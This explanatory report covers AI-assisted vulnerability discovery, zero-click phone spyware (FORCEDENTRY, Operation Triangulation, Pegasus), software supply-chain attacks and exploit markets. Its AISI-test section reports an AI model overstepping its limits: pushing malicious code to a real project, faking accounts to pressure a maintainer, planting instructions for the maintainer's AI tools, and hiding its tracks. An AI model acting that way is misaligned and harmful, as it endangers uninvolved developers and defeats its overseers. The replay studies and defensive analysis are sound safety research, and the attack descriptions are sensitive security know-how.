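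Arteris, which sells chip technology, suggests in *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* that models have few hardware examples to learn from. By its count, there is about 10,000 times as much open-source software as open-source hardware. This probably holds models back when they read designs, but it matters less if they can learn by experiment, as Lyu and colleagues' agents did. Automated tools that aren't language models have already found new chip flaws by experiment. For example, the program described in *Fuzzilicon* tests a processor with huge numbers of generated inputs, and it found two previously unknown speculative-execution flaws in an Intel chip. So at least some of these discoveries don't depend on rare human insight.

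### Would a flood of chip flaws be harder to fix?

If AI does start to find chip flaws in large numbers, companies won't be able to replace the processors overnight the way they can send out a software patch. MacDonald and colleagues note that a flaw in a chip's circuits, or in the startup code permanently built into it, stays in every device sold. Most owners keep their hardware for years.

Even flaws that software can block take a long time to deal with. AMD disclosed two speculative flaws in July 2025 and said that its newest generation of processors was not vulnerable. In November 2026 it corrected that statement and disclosed a third flaw. According to The Hacker News, Google had by then protected its cloud customers from each other, but blocking leaks inside a virtual machine needed an operating-system fix that some suppliers had not released. Customers then had to stop the machine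 completely and start it again, not just reboot it. Companies with their own servers also needed new firmware.

Firmware fixes face similar delays. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) describes a bug in the code that starts many servers. Google's AI found it in May 2026, and Anthropic's found it independently in early September. The code's maintainers merged a fix on October 15, but each hardware maker then had to prepare its own update, and Anthropic expects the rollout to take months.

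However, almost nobody has had to throw away a processor because of Spectre. Its successors have mostly led to patches and slower computers, though ten fixes that each slow a machine by 3% would together make it about 26% slower. A cloud company can protect many customers at once, often before the flaw is public, and an owner who runs only trusted programs can sometimes skip a fix to keep the speed.

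AI can also catch flaws before a chip is manufactured. MacDonald and colleagues' system has checked more than 800 proposed code changes in four months, which should make future chips safer but doesn't protect those already in use. A surge in discoveries would therefore do the most harm in the years before owners replace their current machines. Even then, the harm would probably come more from slower machines and lost engineering time than from stolen data, as long as thieves have easier ways in. If AI also helped defenders close those easier ways in, side-channels would become more attractive, first to states that can be patient.

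## How can a phone be attacked without a tap?

A phone starts processing a message before its owner looks at the screen. It has to decrypt the text, identify the type of any attached file, shrink a photo to a thumbnail and write the notification. It also has to do some processing on an incoming call before it can ring. A zero-click attack exploits a flaw in the software that does this early processing, so it can succeed without the owner tapping anything.

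Anyone who knows a phone's number can send it a message with a file attached, and the sender chooses what the file contains. The phone then has to decode that file. Dozens of image formats exist, some decades old, and each has its own rules for compressing a picture. Beer and Groß (2021), two researchers at Google's Project Zero, found that a quirk in iMessage, Apple's messaging service, exposed the code for more than 20 image formats to strangers, probably hundreds of thousands of lines. One serious mistake in that code can be enough to let an attacker in.

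Earlier phone attacks often needed the victim to do something. In 2016, customers of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments, sent their targets text messages with a link that the target had to tap for the attack to work. A wary target could delete the message, but wariness doesn't help against a zero-click attack, which requires no action from the target.

### FORCEDENTRY, stage by stage

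In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found Pegasus, NSO's spyware, which can read messages and turn on the microphone and camera. Some months later, the researchers re-examined a backup of the phone and noticed odd image files that had arrived just before the infection. They called the exploit FORCEDENTRY, and Citizen Lab's *FORCEDENTRY NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild* (2021) dates its use to February 2021 or earlier.

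Project Zero then analyzed the files. Their names ended in ".gif", a format used for short animations. Apple wanted these animations to loop forever, so iMessage made an altered copy of each one soon after it arrived, well before showing it to the user. The copying code ignored the file's name and guessed the format from the contents. The important files were actually PDFs, so the phone opened them with its PDF software.

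Each PDF contained an image in a compression format designed in the late 1990s for scanned documents. A flaw in the code for that format let NSO read and change memory outside the image. An attacker would usually want to run a small program next, but this format has no way to contain one. However, its drawing commands can combine black and white dots by simple logic, such as "make this dot black if both of those are black", and enough of these operations can carry out any computation. NSO used more than 70,000 of them to build a small computer inside the image decoder. Beer and Groß considered the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

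The attack was still inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the rest of the phone. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the attackers escaped using only logic bugs. At this stage, the attackers combined legitimate features in a way Apple hadn't foreseen, without overwriting memory. The exploit also deleted the image file that had delivered it, then reported the phone's model and software version to an outside server and fetched the next stage, which the researchers never obtained.

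Pegasus also deleted traces of itself, but it left some entries in one of the phone's databases. Citizen Lab had seen this incomplete deletion only in Pegasus infections, so it helped to identify NSO. The researchers sent the files to Apple on September 7, and Apple released a fix six days later. By then the exploit had been in use for about seven months.

### Four zero-days in one chain

In 2023 the security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had been breaking into its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an iMessage attachment, and Kaspersky's analysts found that it chained together four zero-days (Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin, 2023).

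One flaw, in an obscure font-drawing instruction that had been in the code since the early 1990s, let the attackers run code when the phone processed the attachment. Another gave them access to all of the phone's memory. Newer iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive memory even from someone with that access, so the attackers needed a third flaw to get around it. They then had full control of the phone, but before installing the spyware they cleared away their traces and opened an invisible browser window on a web page that checked who the victim was. If the phone passed the check, the attackers used the fourth flaw, in the Safari browser, and then installed the spyware.

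The attackers already controlled the phone when they went to all this trouble. They most likely did so to keep the spyware off phones they weren't targeting, where a researcher might have found it.

The attackers got past the hardware protection through a feature of Apple's chips that Apple's own software doesn't use. Larin and colleagues couldn't find the feature described in any public source or work out how anyone had learned about it, so skill alone may not have been enough for this attack.

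### Cases from 2025 and 2026

NSO's customers still use iMessage to attack phones. According to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), a zero-click exploit put Pegasus on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement, with signs of infection from December 2025 and January 2026. The student saw nothing unusual, but had the phone examined after receiving a threat notification from Apple, which sends these warnings to people it believes have been targeted with spyware.

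Citizen Lab believes that Apple had already blocked the exploit in iOS 18.4.1. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) dates that update to April 2025, about eight months before the infection. If Citizen Lab is right, the phone was running old software and an update would have stopped the attack. It would also show that spyware customers can still infect phones with an n-day, at least when the target has put off updates.

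The student was one of at least 14 people in Serbia's student movement, civil society and opposition who had recently received Apple's warnings. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, at some point in 2026. Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) notes that the Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks of this kind, and that NSO says it sells to government agencies to fight serious crime and terrorism.

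Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, reached devices at the news network Al Jazeera through online ads. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that the ads came from Discover-Tech, which presents itself as an ordinary advertising company. When an ad loaded, it sent the device's advertising ID and internet address to a Discover-Tech server. The server returned attack code only if the device belonged to a target, so the advertising networks had nothing harmful to detect in the ad itself. Victims had to open a page or app that carried ads, but they didn't have to click an ad.

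Leaked files from a rival spyware company, Intellexa, had already described infection through ads, and Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) judged them genuine. But Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) presents the Al Jazeera case as the first technical demonstration that anyone had used the method on real victims. The evidence came mostly from Al Jazeera's traffic logs, in which infected devices contacted the same kinds of server in the same order. Al Jazeera also recovered a file from a Windows computer that closely resembled a Candiru tool from 2021. Nobody recovered the exploit that broke into the browser or app.

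Attackers targeted at least 45 devices at Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) describes infections on the devices of at least 45 journalists, but fewer devices may have been infected than targeted.

Much less is known about an attack that Apple disclosed on September 28, 2026. Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the same library for drawing images and PDFs that NSO had attacked with FORCEDENTRY. Apple said the flaw may have been used in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific people using versions of iOS before iOS 27. It credited the security team at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, with finding the flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to ‘Extremely Sophisticated Attack’*).

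Two days later the security firm Calif showed that a malicious PDF could trigger the flaw and crash an iPhone or a Mac. A crash falls short of taking over the device, and Calif didn't have a copy of the real attack. How the attackers delivered their file is unknown, but The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges* (2026) describes two hints that point to WhatsApp. Meta found the flaw, and a recent version of WhatsApp checks PDFs for suspicious fonts. Calif called the new checks circumstantial evidence. Its first write-up suggested that WhatsApp could deliver such a file, though the victim would have had to open a chat from a trusted contact. Calif later removed that sentence. The attack may have been zero-click, but no public evidence settles the question. The attackers' identity and the number of victims aren't public either.

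### What makes a phone harder to attack

Apple added a sandbox called BlastDoor to iMessage in iOS 14, which came out in September 2020. Citizen Lab suspects that BlastDoor stopped NSO's previous iMessage exploit from working and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. Any respite for users was short, because FORCEDENTRY was in use within about five months. It got past BlastDoor because the code that copied animations ran outside the sandbox. Apple has since moved that work inside.

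The number of flaws in a chain is another rough measure of its cost. Groß (2020) demonstrated that a single vulnerability in iMessage let an attacker who knew only someone's phone number or email address take control of their iPhone within minutes. The Operation Triangulation chain that Kaspersky analysed in 2023 used four zero-days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a research demonstration doesn't have to hide itself or install spyware. Still, the comparison fits Google's finding that several chains in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities.

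Apple's newest protection uses memory tagging to guard against memory corruption, which attackers used in the first stage of FORCEDENTRY. Memory tagging gives each block of memory a label and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong label. An exploit that reaches outside its own block will usually crash the program before it can do anything useful to the attacker. Apple built an always-on version, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, into the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Apple said its own security team tried and failed to rebuild earlier real-world exploit chains to get around the protection. This is encouraging, but a company's test of its own product is weaker evidence than years of failed attempts by people paid to break it.

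Memory tagging also does nothing about logic bugs. Beer and Groß concluded in 2022 that it would have had no effect on FORCEDENTRY's escape from the sandbox. It might have stopped the attack one stage earlier, when the image decoder wrote outside its memory. To avoid the protection completely, an attacker needs logic bugs for every stage, and those may be hard to find.

People who expect to be targets can also turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that blocks most kinds of message attachment, disables link previews and restricts some features of web pages. This reduces the amount of code a stranger can reach. The best evidence for it comes from BLASTPASS, an NSO exploit that could infect fully updated iPhones in 2023. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes its use against someone who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington.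 Apple confirmed to Citizen Lab at the time that Lockdown Mode blocked the exploit.

Google's Advanced Protection adds security on Android, and in 2026 WhatsApp introduced a strict setting that blocks attachments from people outside the user's contacts. Blocking attachments is a problem for a journalist who relies on documents from strangers. Most other people have little reason to accept the inconvenience of such settings as long as zero-click attacks remain rare.

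### Are only a few people targeted?

A zero-click message costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker could in principle target a very large number of people. In 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp calls to attack more than 1,400 phones in the two weeks that investigators could observe. At that rate it would have attacked about 36,000 phones in a year, which is many people to spy on but only about one in 40,000 of WhatsApp's users at the time.

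Attackers hold back partly because every use risks losing the exploit. NSO lost FORCEDENTRY for all of its customers at once because of one activist's backup. Price also limits use. Recorded Future (2025) expects users of Predator, Intellexa's spyware, to save it for valuable targets because the licences are expensive, though the company also sees more attacks on business executives than before. Cheaper exploits, whether from kits that have spread to criminals or from AI systems that can build browser exploit chains, would weaken both reasons.

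Attackers also have less to protect once a flaw is public. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, November 2026) reported that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had planted malicious code on legitimate websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and a US chemical industry association. The code stole data from vulnerable phones, in some cases without a click. An attack like this can reach any visitor with an outdated phone. Discover-Tech's ads had an even wider reach. According to Smalley, they directed millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers, probably for tracking, so the attackers chose to infect only a few of the devices they could reach.

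Nobody knows how many people zero-click attacks have hit. Even for Operation Triangulation, a well-studied case, Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) quotes an estimate of "dozens if not thousands of iPhones" over four years. In August 2026 Apple sent threat notifications to people in 110 countries but didn't say how many people it notified. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that more than a third of all countries bought spyware or similar technology between 2011 and 2023. Those buyers probably have far more targets than researchers have confirmed.

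The main reason for the gap is that victims can't see the attack. In European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026), a Citizen Lab researcher says that an ordinary user can discover it only through a notification. Evidence also disappears. The Triangulation spyware ran only in memory, so restarting the phone removed it. Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* reports that, without a restart, the spyware deleted itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period.

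Suppose spyware infects 1,000 phones. Apple notices 300 of the attacks and warns the owners, 30 of them ask an expert for help, and half of their phones still hold usable traces. The public record would show 15 infections. A warning alone wouldn't add to that count, because it indicates that someone was targeted but doesn't prove that the attack succeeded.

The confirmed cases are also a skewed sample. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International work mainly with activists and journalists, while a company may prefer not to disclose that its chief executive was hacked. Project Zero knew in 2021 that NSO sold zero-click attacks on Android phones, but it had no samples to study.

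A complete list of infected phones would still leave out most of the people whose secrets were on those phones. Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou while he was a member of the European Parliament's committee investigating Pegasus. He counts as one victim, but the attackers could have had access to the committee's confidential documents and deliberations.

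## How does one compromised supplier reach thousands of victims?

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, published a lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He showed that reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, isn't enough to know that the program does only what it appears to do. Before a computer can run that text, another program, a compiler, usually has to translate it into machine instructions, and a malicious compiler can add something that isn't in the source.

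Suppose a compiler recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret master password while translating it. The password program's source will show nothing wrong, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick. Thompson then found a way to hide it there too. Programmers generally use the old version of a compiler to translate the new one, so a compromised compiler can recognise its own source and add the trick again. Its author can then delete the trick from the source, and every later version will still contain it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

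Heaton (2026) points out in *The worm you catch by opening a file* that a single business application typically uses hundreds of packages, or ready-made pieces of code, that nobody chose individually. Whoever controls one of those packages can reach everyone who uses it. The attacker has to break into the supplier only once, and the supplier's ordinary deliveries then carry the attack to customers who might have been very hard to break into directly.

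### Poisoned updates

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing large computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network in 2019 and tampered with the system that turned Orion's source code into finished software. The source code itself stayed clean, much as in Thompson's lecture. From March 2020 the company sent out the compromised updates under its own digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

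The spies used their access at only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, less than 1% of the customers they could have entered. This probably helped them stay hidden for about nine months. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, caught them in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered a new device for an employee's login.

In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military intelligence took control of the updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. By April it had put a backdoor into the program, and on June 27 it used the backdoor to release malware that spread through company networks and made computers unusable. Victims noticed the malware at once, but the backdoor had been in place for about ten weeks. The damage reached multinationals with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk. The White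 House put the total at more than $10 billion, so the pre-AI baseline already includes a supply-chain attack on that scale.

### A patiently won role

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years in his spare time. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The next year, previously unknown accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. These accounts were probably fake and coordinated with Jia Tan, who later became a co-maintainer and published releases.

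In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a particular key take over many Linux machines through their remote login service. It got into several test versions of Linux but hadn't yet reached the stable versions that most servers run. About five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he found the backdoor when he investigated the delay.

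Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The operation took well over two years, nearly all of it spent on ordinary maintenance work, and it failed because one person investigated a half-second delay.

### Hijacked accounts and packages that spread themselves

Attackers can skip those years of work if they take over an account that people already trust. In September 2025 a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself, appeared in npm, the public store from which most JavaScript software gets its packages. The worm, named Shai-Hulud, began with hijacked publishing accounts. When a programmer installed an infected package, it searched the machine for credentials and used any that could publish packages to add itself to that programmer's packages. CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. A developer reported the worm within about a day, but a second wave in November infected several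 hundred more packages.

A group called TeamPCP carried out attacks of this kind repeatedly in 2026. On March 24 it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code, and used it to get the maintainer's login for PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.

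PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about three hours. LiteLLM normally has about 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older, safe versions. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, reports that one user found a strange file after installing another program that depends on LiteLLM. The attackers had also written "teampcp owns BerriAI" across the pages of the company behind LiteLLM.

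TeamPCP's attacks exposed over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026). Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, on August 26 over their alleged involvement (Cluley, 2026, *Shai-Hulud hackers*).

By then TeamPCP had published its worm's code for anyone to use, with a note saying that the worm was "vibecoded", or written by an AI with little human checking. If that is true, AI helped make a worm that did real damage, but the group may have been boasting. The claim also doesn't show whether TeamPCP could have written the worm without AI. The 2025 worm may not be an AI-free comparison, because researchers at Palo Alto Networks suspected from its comments and emojis that a language model had written part of it too. Publishing the code may have mattered more than how it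 was written, since copying a working worm takes little skill with or without AI.

In August, a new wave called ChainDrop infected 444 packages that together have about two billion downloads a month, according to Heaton. Just opening an infected project in a code editor could compromise a programmer's computer. In October, after the arrests, a Shai-Hulud variant got into a package from the company Tensorlake. Cross (2026) warns in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that this variant deletes the victim's files if someone cancels the stolen credentials, which is normally a defender's first step. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such worms went from novel to ordinary within the year.

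### A hijacked web service

A website often loads small programs from other companies each time someone visits, for example to count visitors or show ads. The visitor's browser runs whatever those companies send. Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that analyses how people use websites, supplies one such program. Between August 27 and September 3, 2026, attackers linked to Russian intelligence added malicious code to that program as part of the phone-hacking campaign that also used compromised websites.

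The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that the code checked each visitor's phone and browser, then sent a matching chain of n-day exploits. The French security company Sekoia discovered the campaign in mid-October, about seven weeks after the attackers had altered the program and well after that part of the attack had ended. Sekoia couldn't tell whether the attackers wanted to reach visitors to particular sites or as many outdated phones as possible. Some of the sites dealt with drones, missiles and special forces, which suggests that at least some of the visitors were of particular interest to the attackers.

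### Does faking trust take years?

Of these attackers, only Jia Tan spent years earning trust. The others, in some cases within hours, took over trust that a company or volunteer had already built. Faking a trusted contributor may take years, but that protects software only against attackers who have no account to steal, and TeamPCP had half a million credentials.

AI could still change the patient route, mainly by reducing the labor it takes. Suppose a persona like Jia Tan takes two hours of work a week for two years, or about 200 hours. Running 50 of them, each in a different project, would take about 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. A spy agency could staff that, but most criminals would have better uses for their time. If a language model writes the improvements and the friendly emails, one person might manage all 50.

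The two years are harder to shorten, because maintainers look at an account's age and history. Useful improvements may also earn less trust once anyone can produce them with AI. But an attacker with 50 personas can wait that long, and needs only one of them to succeed.

### The attack during a British test

In July 2026, an AI model tried a hurried version of this attack on a real project without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". The models included Claude Mythos 5, made by the US company Anthropic.

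AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

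The worst run began with a mistake by the testers, whose instructions wrongly ruled out the intended route to the flag. This made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 detected a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project the machine might be downloading and picked one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

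Mythos 5 then submitted a malicious change to the project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also hid instructions where the maintainer's AI coding tools might read them, to try to get the tools to run harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

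The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security staff discovered the attack on July 28, three days after the first unauthorised actions, because the model was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

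The bad instructions don't fully explain what happened, since in some runs models behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI, apparently treating it as part of a simulation.

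### What the replays found

In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* summarises a longer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In that study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated responses instead of the real internet.

During the original attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". The researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real.

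Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained the full 16 additions. When the researchers gave it the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 replays.

Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the test's designers had planted the project as bait, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the bad arguments always favoured carrying on with the task. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to its details.

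They also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of a similar kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

The newer Claude models' low rates are less reassuring because those models were much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as harmless. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and when it gave up on an attack, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account.

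These results are about what models do without being asked, whereas a criminal would ask for an attack. For misuse, it matters more whether the model's filters block the request and whether the attack would work.

### How close did it come to XZ?

Mythos 5 and Jia Tan both targeted volunteers, disguised harmful code as a contribution and seem to have used fake accounts to apply pressure. Collin received complaints from several apparent strangers over months, while Mythos 5 created its strangers in a few days, at almost no cost, as a small part of a longer task. This is fairly strong evidence that AI can automate the social side of such an attack.

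But the model's attempt achieved very little. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, published official releases and got a backdoor into several versions of Linux without anyone objecting. Mythos 5 had no record of useful work and never got permission to change the project, and people soon doubted its code publicly. Its target, which the model described as a "tiny hobby repo", was also far less important, so an accepted change would have reached few people.

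The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model's task was to solve a puzzle quickly, which didn't call for two years of building relationships. The evidence so far shows only that AI can imitate the pressure campaign. Nobody has published a test of whether an AI system could keep up a helpful persona for two years, and such a test would be hard to run without deceiving real volunteers.

### What the usual defences would have stopped

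People often propose signing, reproducible builds and dependency checks as technical remedies for supply-chain attacks. Each stops some attacks, but the cases above got past at least one of them, and sometimes more.

A digital signature proves that a file came from whoever holds a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. This stops someone from swapping the file on its way to the customer, but it doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the supplier. SolarWinds signed its own poisoned updates, and Jia Tan signed the XZ releases as a legitimate maintainer. Newer systems also certify where and how a package was built, but Cross reports that the Tensorlake worm generated valid certificates of this kind for the packages it infected.

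Reproducible builds let independent people turn the same source code into exactly the same finished file. If their file differs from the supplier's, someone has tampered with the build. This check would have exposed the SolarWinds attack if outsiders had had access to Orion's source code, which is secret. In the XZ case, part of the backdoor was in the release file but not in the project's public code. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference, but anyone who built from the release file would have reproduced the backdoor. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed that people can also detect the backdoor in Thompson's compiler by building the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

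Dependency checks look for known malware or known flaws in the packages a program uses. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a version of the worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's own malware scanning in September 2026. Scanners are also software with their own suppliers, and attackers stole the LiteLLM developers' login through a scanner.

A simpler precaution is to wait a week before installing any new version. The table compares it with signing and reproducible builds.

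| Case | Would a signature check have stopped it? | Would an independent rebuild have exposed it? | Would a week's wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No, the company signed it | Yes, but outsiders had no source code | No, it stayed hidden for nine months |
| XZ Utils | No, the attacker was a maintainer | Only from the public code, not the release file | No, it stayed hidden for five weeks |
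| LiteLLM | No, the attackers had the maintainer's login | Probably, if the public code was clean | Yes, it lasted three hours |
| Tensorlake | No, the worm made valid certificates | Probably, if the public code was clean | Yes, it lasted about a day |
| Plerdy | Only if websites had checked for changes | No, the attackers altered the live program | No, browsers load the program at every visit |

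Websites can tell a browser to reject an outside program that has changed. This check would probably have stopped the Plerdy attack, but few websites use it for programs that suppliers update often, because the browser would also reject every legitimate update.

None of these measures would have stopped Mythos 5 if the maintainer had approved its malicious change. The project itself would have published the change, and an independent rebuild would have matched the published version. The only safeguard was a person reading the change carefully, and many projects have just one reviewer, who is unpaid and often tired.

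Waiting a week before installing a new package version works well against noisy worms, but only because someone else installs or examines it in the meantime. The delay also leaves customers exposed for an extra week when the new version fixes a flaw.

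## Who buys exploits, at what price, and where do they end up?

Many attackers use exploits that somebody else wrote. Turning a flaw in a phone into a reliable attack can take experts months, so people buy and sell finished exploits. Sellers can go to the software's maker, a government or criminals.

Companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for privately reporting flaws in their products so that they can fix them. Since November 2025, Apple has offered up to $2 million for the kind of exploit chain that spyware companies use, and more than twice that with bonuses. Most rewards are far smaller. Apple said in October 2025 that it had paid $35 million to more than 800 researchers over about five years, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

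Governments buy exploits to use them, so the seller has to keep the flaw secret from the product's maker. In *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, Uren (2025) argues that governments can't realistically develop all their exploits themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spy agency, has its own exploit writers, but it wants to use its exploits quietly for years. The FBI often needs evidence quickly and may have to defend its methods in court, so the NSA has good reason not to lend the FBI its best tools. Many smaller agencies can't afford a team of exploit writers.

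Some private firms, such as Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, employ researchers to develop exploits and sell only to the US and its close allies. Others are brokers, which buy exploits from outside researchers and resell them. The best-known brokers are Zerodium in the US, Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates and Operation Zero in Russia, which claims to sell only to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

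Criminals trade more ordinary exploits on forums. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study by the security company BI.ZONE of forum adverts from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%, mostly through third-party add-ons. Some deals closed in under six hours. Only a quarter of the adverts claimed that the exploit worked on current software versions, and BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

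### Paying for something you can't inspect

Exploits are awkward to sell because explaining how one works may remove the buyer's need to pay for it, but without an explanation the buyer risks paying for something useless. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, notes that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before buying it, and that it may lose value while they hesitate. Even an honest sale can go wrong, because the maker of the affected product might fix the flaw the following week.

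Buyers protect themselves by paying in stages. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that in 2013 it bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash software for $45,000, in three monthly instalments. Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive who stole exploits from his employer, signed similar contracts with the broker Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the broker generally paid part of the price once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and the rest if the exploit kept working. One contract included an initial payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000. Another included $10,000 a month for at least three months of support, since a software update can break an exploit and the seller may be able to repair it.

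On criminal forums, an administrator often holds the buyer's money until the buyer has tested the goods. A broker gives governments similar protection by testing the exploit and risking its own reputation on it. But a seller who uses a broker gives up control over who gets the exploit next.

### Advertised and paid prices

The famous prices come mostly from brokers' adverts. They are maximums, usually for a complete chain that takes over a fully updated phone:

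| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | Zero-click iPhone chain |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million | Zero-click Android chain |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | Full iPhone or Android chain |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | Zero-click iPhone chain |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | $4 million | Full chain through the Telegram app |
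| August 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | $20 million | Taking over any smartphone by text message |

Advertising a high price costs a broker very little and attracts both sellers and journalists. Operation Zero's offer of $20 million was a hundred times its previous one, and it's hard to believe that the real value of a phone exploit rose that much at once. Zerodium said in 2015 that it had actually paid $1 million for an iPhone attack, but outsiders couldn't check.

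Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, found in 2017 that most exploits on the government market sold for far less than the widely publicized prices. A flaw in an office printer costs less than a way into every iPhone. A buyer may also need several exploits to build one chain.

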